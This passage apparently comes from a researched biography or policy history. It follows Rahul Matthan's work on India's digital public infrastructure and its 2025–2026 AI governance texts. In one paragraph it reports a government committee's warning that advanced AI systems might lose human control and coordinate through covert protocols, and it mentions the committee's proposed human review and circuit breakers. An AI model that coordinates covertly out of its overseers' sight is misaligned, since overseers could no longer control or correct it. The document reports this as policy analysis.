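In *The Third Way*, a newspaper column named after the book, Matthan reduced Bradford's three models to two. He argued that the United States and China both let technology companies govern digital life through the design of their platforms, though in China under strict state supervision, while Europe governs it by legislation. In his view, American companies' decisions serve shareholders, Chinese companies' decisions serve national security, and European rules arrive after the harm. India's model, the third way, would write Europe's principles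 into the infrastructure itself, so that companies could build whatever they liked on top but could not avoid the principles.

The weak point is the pairing of America with China. Shruti Rajagopalan, the economist who interviewed Matthan for Mercatus Center, thought there were four models, because an American company can act first and apologise later, while a Chinese company that displeases the state is not forgiven. Matthan conceded that he might be "overfitting just because I like three". The pairing also obscures a similarity between India and China if what matters is who controls the code, since Indian regulators control the protocols. Matthan replies that they design only the protocol and leave companies free to operate on top of it. That difference is real, but it depends on the regulators' restraint and the terms on which they admit companies.

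Those terms can be strict. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), a non-profit company, runs UPI, and only firms the Reserve Bank permits to handle payments may connect to it. Rajagopalan objected that economists expect public infrastructure to be open to all, and that this system had strengthened the existing banks. Matthan agreed that wider access would be better but said the Reserve Bank would never let a digital system undermine its licensing. He had attended two or three NPCI board meetings as an outside expert and found the board independent, though he cautioned that this was anecdotal. He had also pressed NPCI, so far without success, to publish its code as open source.

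### The G20 and the vocabulary

Matthan advised the Finance Ministry on digital public infrastructure during India's G20 presidency, from December 2022 to November 2023. This work was his most direct connection with an international text on the subject.

The G20's digital ministers agreed on a framework for DPI in Bengaluru in August 2023, and the leaders welcomed it in their New Delhi declaration that September. The framework describes DPI as shared digital systems that should be secure and interoperable and can be built on open standards. The leaders also endorsed recommendations on using DPI to widen access to finance, which the World Bank had prepared for the finance ministries' side of the G20. The framework and the recommendations are both voluntary.

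The framework has much in common with the Carnegie essay of three months earlier, especially on interoperability and the role of private firms. But its definition omits the essay's most distinctive idea, legal obligations written into code, and places DPI under "applicable legal frameworks". Many governments and international bodies negotiated the wording, and the ideas it shares with the essay were common among people working on such systems. Matthan's post gave him access to the finance discussions, but it does not show that any phrase in either document was his.

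Matthan did not coin "digital public infrastructure" either. In January 2020 the American media scholar Ethan Zuckerman used the phrase for publicly funded alternatives to commercial social media. India's systems predated the name. Nandan Nilekani led the Aadhaar project, and volunteers from iSPIRT, a technology think tank, worked on UPI and the other systems they called India Stack. NITI Aayog, the government's policy institute, published the main discussion paper on DEPA in August 2020. Massally and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that people in Brazil, Estonia and India understood the approach without yet using the abbreviation DPI.

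Matthan did help to define what "digital public infrastructure" covers. Rajagopalan's complaint about access rested on the idea of a public good, which nobody can be excluded from. Matthan replied that Indians spoke of digital public *infrastructure* because "digital public goods" already had a definition that much of India's infrastructure would not meet. The new term had no settled meaning, so people could apply it to systems with closed code or restricted access. That made it convenient for diplomacy, but it also allowed governments to call a system public without opening it to everyone.

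The history of the term "techno-legal" is less clear. The Carnegie essay puts it in quotation marks and adds "if it can be referred to as such", which suggests that its authors did not consider the term established. Matthan has always credited the idea to the American lawyer Lawrence Lessig, who argued in 1999 that computer code governs behaviour online much as law does. Matthan's own contribution was to present India's systems as a working example of Lessig's idea and to make the case to officials and newspaper readers. Indian officials later extended techno-legal methods to AI.

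### Exclusion, missing laws and binary code

The best evidence of harm concerns Aadhaar and food rations. Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar ran a large randomised trial in the state of Jharkhand, where some ration shops began to check recipients' fingerprints against Aadhaar. The checks did not reduce fraud on average, but recipients who had not previously linked an Aadhaar number to their ration entitlement lost about a tenth of their benefits.

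Matthan answers complaints about compulsory Aadhaar largely from his own experience. He told the Mercatus Center that he almost always refuses to show his number and that people usually back down, though he allowed that this may be because he is "a lawyer with a slightly scary reputation". The main exception he named was welfare, where the government requires Aadhaar to stop people from claiming twice. But a failed check does the most damage in welfare, and someone collecting rice cannot refuse as he does. His stronger argument is that Aadhaar gave many more people a usable form of identity. Before Aadhaar, he estimated, perhaps 250 million Indians had one, not counting voter cards, and by 2024 more than 1.3 billion had an Aadhaar number. But a system that brings in hundreds of millions of people can still cut off some of the poorest.

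A second criticism is that India built these systems before it had laws to restrain them. Matthan accepts the description, saying that "the chicken came before the egg" and that for more than a decade people relied mainly on protections within the technology. He added that since the Supreme Court's 2017 privacy judgment, officials he works with sometimes ask whether a plan would pass the court's test. Mishra and Agarwal are less reassured, arguing that complex data-sharing systems without legal safeguards endanger individual rights and make the government harder to hold to account. In 2010, Matthan had given a similar warning about the identity project.

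Rules written in code are also hard to contest. A judge can excuse a late payment or read a vague clause generously, but a protocol can only permit or block a transaction. Matthan told the Mercatus Center that protocols allow no "shades of gray", and he presented this as a trade-off for reliable compliance. If the system wrongly rejects someone, there may be no official with the power to make an exception.

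The same difficulty arises when regulators write the rules. Massally and colleagues see an advantage in letting a regulator change policy by adjusting a protocol, which is more direct than issuing regulations. But new regulations usually prompt a public consultation, and a change to a protocol might escape that scrutiny. Matthan proposes handing the protocols to independent, non-profit standards bodies like those that maintain the World Wide Web. Such bodies could keep a ministry or a large company from capturing the rules, but they would not give the rejected ration recipient anywhere to appeal.

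## Government work on artificial intelligence, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 Matthan sat on two official committees on artificial intelligence (AI), the Reserve Bank's for finance and MeitY's for the whole economy. Both listed him as a partner at Trilegal and did not mention Takshashila. MeitY's committee made techno-legal regulation part of India's AI policy and decided against a separate AI law, but the government began to prepare one less than a year later.

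### The Reserve Bank's seven sutras

The Reserve Bank of India set up a committee on 26 December 2024 to write a Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of AI, or FREE-AI. Pushpak Bhattacharyya, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, chaired it. The other seven members were Matthan, Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, Debjani Ghosh of NITI Aayog, Abhishek Singh of MeitY, a Reserve Bank official, and executives from HDFC Bank and Microsoft.

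The committee's report, which the Reserve Bank of India (2025) published in August, sets out seven principles called *sutras*, after the short rules of classical Sanskrit texts. The explanations here follow the version that MeitY's committee adopted three months later:

- Trust is the foundation: without trust, people will not take up AI.
- People first: humans should keep final control as far as possible.
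- Innovation over restraint: other things being equal, responsible innovation comes before caution.
- Fairness and equity: AI should not discriminate, least of all against marginalised groups.
- Accountability: someone identifiable answers for each system.
- Understandable by design: users and regulators get explanations they can follow.
- Safety, resilience and sustainability: systems should withstand shocks and use resources sparingly.

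The third sutra attracts the most attention, but it applies only when other things are equal, so it gives no guidance when a new product is also dangerous.

The committee made 26 recommendations. To encourage AI, it proposed "shared infrastructure to democratise access to data and compute", a sandbox for testing new products, Indian-built models for finance, and lighter compliance for low-risk uses. To limit the risks, it recommended that each bank's board approve an AI policy and that banks cover AI in their audits, report incidents and tell customers when they are dealing with a machine. Most of these safeguards are duties for boards and auditors rather than rules built into software. The committee also drafted AI-specific additions to the Reserve Bank's existing directions, and its main recommendations do not include a new statute.

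The Reserve Bank has since made more specific demands. Nadkarni (2026) reported in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* that in early June the Reserve Bank gave banks until the end of the month to submit board-approved assessments of their vulnerability to cyberattacks that use the most advanced AI. On 24 June it published draft guidance on the risks of models, including AI systems that banks buy from other companies.

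### The India AI Governance Guidelines

MeitY appointed its drafting committee in July 2025, with Ravindran as chairman. Ghosh, Singh and Matthan also joined, so half of the Reserve Bank's committee worked on both texts. Sharad Sharma, co-founder of the think tank iSPIRT, was also a member. Matthan was not the committee's designated lead writer.

The committee revised a draft that a subcommittee under the government's Principal Scientific Adviser had written. MeitY published that draft in January 2025, and it drew more than 2,500 responses. The final text lists Ravindran, Ghosh and Sharma as members of the subcommittee, but not Matthan. *The Hindu*, in a report reposted as LexisNexis' *India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025), called the final version a significantly changed revision. Matthan therefore took part in the stage when much of the text changed, though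 nobody outside the committee can tell which changes were his.

The *India AI Governance Guidelines*, which MeitY released on 5 November 2025, adapted the seven sutras and credited them to the Reserve Bank's report. Some of the committee's members had also worked on that report, which helps explain why the sutras appear in both.

The committee concluded that "at this stage, a separate law to regulate AI is not needed", because existing laws already cover many of the harms. Someone who uses a deepfake to impersonate another person can be prosecuted under the Information Technology Act and the criminal code, and the 2023 data protection Act covers companies that train models on personal data without consent. The committee based this conclusion on its "current assessment of risks", and its long-term plan includes new laws for emerging risks.

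It also found gaps that needed amendments sooner. The Information Technology Act protects "intermediaries", such as telephone companies and search engines, from liability for content that others produce, as long as they do not modify it. A chatbot writes its own answers, so the protection may not apply. The law against prenatal sex selection also has a gap, because an AI model that reads scans could reveal the sex of a foetus.

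The committee proposed *graded liability*, under which a company's responsibility depends on what it does, how much risk it could anticipate and how much care it took. Companies would start with voluntary standards, some of which regulators could later make compulsory. A national database would collect reports of AI incidents without the threat of penalties, so that companies would have less reason to hide them. The committee also advised regulators to avoid licences and compulsory approvals unless they judged them necessary.

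The committee dealt briefly with the more extreme risks. It listed loss of control over AI among six categories of risk, and warned that advanced systems might coordinate through covert protocols. It recommended human review at critical decision points, and suggested automatic circuit breakers for systems that act too fast for such review, as in high-speed share trading.

The committee proposed an AI Governance Group of ministries and regulators to coordinate all this, with a committee of experts to advise it. The government created both in April 2026, though it named the main body the AI Governance and Economic Group, according to a column by Nadkarni (2026) in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*.

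### Training a model through DEPA

The committee summed up the techno-legal approach as "digital architecture enforces what law requires". It wrote that DPI "offers a unique pathway to adoption" for countries that cannot afford to deploy AI on a large scale by other means. Its main example of a techno-legal measure was "DEPA for AI Training", which adapts India's consent system for data sharing for use in building AI models.

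Suppose a lender wants to train a credit-scoring model on account records from two banks. In a simplified version of such a system, request and consent work as they did for the tailor's loan, but the records go into a protected computing environment instead of to the lender. The lender's program can train on them there, but the lender's staff cannot read them. The software may add random noise during training so that nobody can later extract one customer's details from the model. It also logs which data went into the model, and an auditor can inspect the log.

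Software of this kind can check that a consent record exists, that the request matches its terms and that the training ran on approved data. It cannot check whether the bank's records were accurate, or whether the finished model is fair or has picked up the caste bias of Matthan's 2017 example. The lender could also train another model elsewhere, on data obtained by other means, without the system recording it.

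The committee admitted most of this, noting that privacy techniques can make a model perform worse and that the system has a "limited role to play in governing downstream" effects once training is over. It therefore called for algorithm audits, transparency rules and stricter requirements in sensitive sectors. The audits resemble the learned intermediaries Matthan proposed in 2017, though by 2025 many people were proposing such audits.

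The government developed the techno-legal approach further on 23 January 2026, when the Principal Scientific Adviser's office released a white paper on a techno-legal framework, according to IANS's *Centre releases white paper on strengthening AI governance*. The white paper argued that "command-and-control" laws could not keep up with systems that adapt and cross borders, according to a summary by the Independent Directors Databank (2026). AMLEGALS's *Top 14 Insights from "Techno Legal Whitepaper on Strengthening AI Governance"* lists the framework's four foundations: standard automated checks, audit trails that make accountability measurable, cheap compliance through public infrastructure, and readiness for future technology. The checks would apply at five stages of an AI system's life, starting with data collection.

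The drafters also wanted to use *machine unlearning*, which removes the influence of particular data from a trained model, and synthetic data, which imitates real records. Vision IAS's *White Paper on 'Strengthening AI Governance Through Techno-Legal Framework'* (2026) records the difficulties they acknowledged, such as keeping a model accurate while complying with the rules, and aligning India's requirements with those of other countries. They also saw a need to distinguish the users of AI from its subjects. This distinction matters for the rejected borrower, who is affected by the lender's model but never uses it.

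Like the guidelines, the white paper proposed no separate AI law (Bansal, 2026, *Why India's Latest AI Governance White Paper Rejects a Standalone AI Law*). Matthan's biography at the Future of Privacy Forum does not mention any role in writing the white paper.

### Matthan's other posts and his columns

That biography, which calls Matthan a senior fellow of the Forum, lists several more government bodies. Their work ranges well beyond AI:

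- The National Health Authority, which runs India's public health insurance scheme, had a committee on a strategy for AI in healthcare.
- NITI Aayog's Frontier Tech Hub studies new technologies and advises the government on using them. Matthan is on its expert panel.
- The expert committee for Aadhaar Vision 2032 plans the future of the identity system.
- An advisory group helps the Department of Posts to build a shared system of digital addresses.
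- A working group of the securities regulator, SEBI, is preparing a technology plan for market institutions such as stock exchanges.
- Another committee is aligning Aadhaar with DigiLocker, the government's service for storing official documents.

These posts show that officials keep seeking his advice, especially on DPI. They do not show what he advised or whether anyone followed it.

His newspaper columns show his own views more clearly. A month before the Reserve Bank appointed its committee, Matthan (2024) argued in *Our legislative frameworks must adapt to the rise of AI* that AI makes it harder to assign guilt because its outputs are probabilistic, but that major harms call for tight controls. This is a change from 2017, when he wanted a company held responsible for a biased algorithm even if the bias was unintended.

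The Reserve Bank's committee recommended tolerating a financial firm's first or one-off mistakes, and MeitY's committee repeated the suggestion while insisting on the rule of law. Graded liability also resembles the due diligence defence that Matthan and his Takshashila colleagues proposed to TRAI in November 2017. But the Information Technology Act already required due diligence of intermediaries, so any Indian lawyer on the committee could have suggested graded liability.

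He also returned to his old doubts about consent. In *Do not let mind-reading AI violate our cognitive liberty*, Matthan (2025) wrote of his early work on a data protection law, "I thought a notice and consent regime would be ..." In his *Ex Machina* columns of spring 2025, he qualified his old demand for unbiased decisions, arguing that bias can be a useful shortcut for finding the data that matters. In another column, he considered the many ways AI might develop. He thought people could limit the bad outcomes without predicting which path AI would take, if they were realistic about the consequences of their current actions.

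None of this commits him to opposing an AI law, since his case for techno-legal regulation was against detailed statutes, not short ones.

Takshashila has worked on AI policy separately from Matthan's work for the government. CASI's *Bharath Reddy*, a biography of one of the institution's researchers, credits Takshashila's discussion document on AI governance to Reddy, Nitin Pai, Satya Shoova Sahu, Rijesh Panicker and Sridhar Krishna, but not to Matthan. His AI work for the government came through Trilegal, so it cannot be taken to represent the views of Takshashila's researchers, or their document to represent his.

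### Criticism of the light approach

Many critics objected that the guidelines rely too much on old laws and goodwill. Outlook India's *India's AI Legal Crisis* (2026) points out that the Information Technology Act has no provisions on AI or algorithmic decisions, so courts have to stretch it to cover them. Global Voices' *India's race to adopt AI sparks a deeper question* (2026) criticizes India's framework on human rights grounds, saying it consists of "soft guidelines", data protection rules and an ethics bill that Parliament has not passed.

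Pattanaik (2026), in *From Guidelines to Law*, complained more specifically that India's rules are aimed at companies and hardly touch the state. His example is a widow in Hyderabad who lost her subsidised rice because a state government's computer system confused her late husband, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner of a similar name. Officials trusted the system, and no law required them to review the decision, so she had to prove that she was poor. Thousands of other families lost their rations.

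The case is also a good test of technical safeguards. A consent check would not have caught the error, because it came from matching two people's records. An audit might have found it, but the widow needed an official who could correct it. MeitY's committee recommended human oversight and compulsory complaint procedures, but its guidelines are not binding.

Pattanaik also objected to how India makes binding rules. In February 2026 the government issued what he called India's first binding rules specific to AI, which made labels on deepfakes compulsory. It issued them under the Information Technology Act, which lets a single ministry make and withdraw rules without a vote in Parliament. In March 2024 MeitY had told companies to get permission before releasing "unreliable" models, then backed down about two weeks later after the industry protested.

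In response to criticism that its approach was soft, the committee argued that voluntary measures can adapt quickly and produce evidence for binding rules later. Sandip Patel, the head of IBM in India, called the government's approach "very smart" in IANS's *India regulating AI without stifling innovation and investment* (2026) because it did not deter investment. IBM sells AI, so Patel has an interest in light rules. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) thought India should worry more about the effects of adopting AI than about slowing its development, since India is not building the most advanced models.

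But business leaders disagreed with one another. Sunil Mittal, chairman of the telephone company Bharti Airtel, said that waiting for an accident before regulating would be "foolish", according to Rediff's *Bharti Airtel Chairman Calls For Urgent AI Regulation Before Accidents Occur* (2026). He wanted a global framework like the one for aviation. The arguments about investment also do not apply to Pattanaik's point, because requiring officials to review a cancelled ration would cost AI companies nothing.

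### Towards an AI law

The government changed its position in mid-2026. In December 2025 it still preferred to rely on existing legislation, but on 11 June 2026 Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister in charge of MeitY, said that India needed a new law for AI because the Information Technology Act dated from 2000. On 9 July S. Krishnan, the ministry's most senior civil servant, announced that officials would consult interested groups and begin drafting. Pattanaik quotes him as saying that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation". Krishnan had written the foreword to the guidelines eight months earlier.

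Part of the pressure came from more capable AI. Nadkarni reported that in June a deputy governor of the Reserve Bank said both the bank and a forum of regulators were occupied with models like Mythos, an Anthropic system with strong hacking abilities. Gaps in existing law also remained. When a member of Parliament asked whether chatbots count as intermediaries, a junior minister replied that it depended on the service and what it did. MeitY's committee had asked for an amendment to settle this.

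On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within 30 days. Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026) described the paper as the foundation of a techno-legal framework for AI. Aryan (2026) quotes him in *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw* as saying, "AI cannot be regulated by just having a law." Vaishnaw envisaged a large role for industry in carrying out the rules. On 23 October he said that AI's risks now warranted a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). He had thus kept the techno-legal approach while abandoning the guidelines' position on legislation, and he now presented the approach as a companion to a law.

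On 30 October, without waiting for the ministry, TRAI published draft guidelines on the responsible use of AI in telecommunication systems. Rai (2026), in *TRAI & AI*, traces them to a set of seven principles, almost certainly the sutras. If so, principles that Matthan helped to draft for banks have now influenced a third official text. TRAI's wider approach is older, however. Its 2023 recommendations, described in Digital Watch's *Trusted Connections*, already combined self-regulation for low-risk uses of AI with stricter duties for high-risk ones. The draft's title refers only to telecommunications, the limit that Matthan and his Takshashila colleagues had urged TRAI to observe in 2017.

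The ministry's consultation paper was due by 7 November but had not appeared a month later. The ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, amid worldwide concern about AI and encryption (Hindustan Times, *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*, 6 December 2026).
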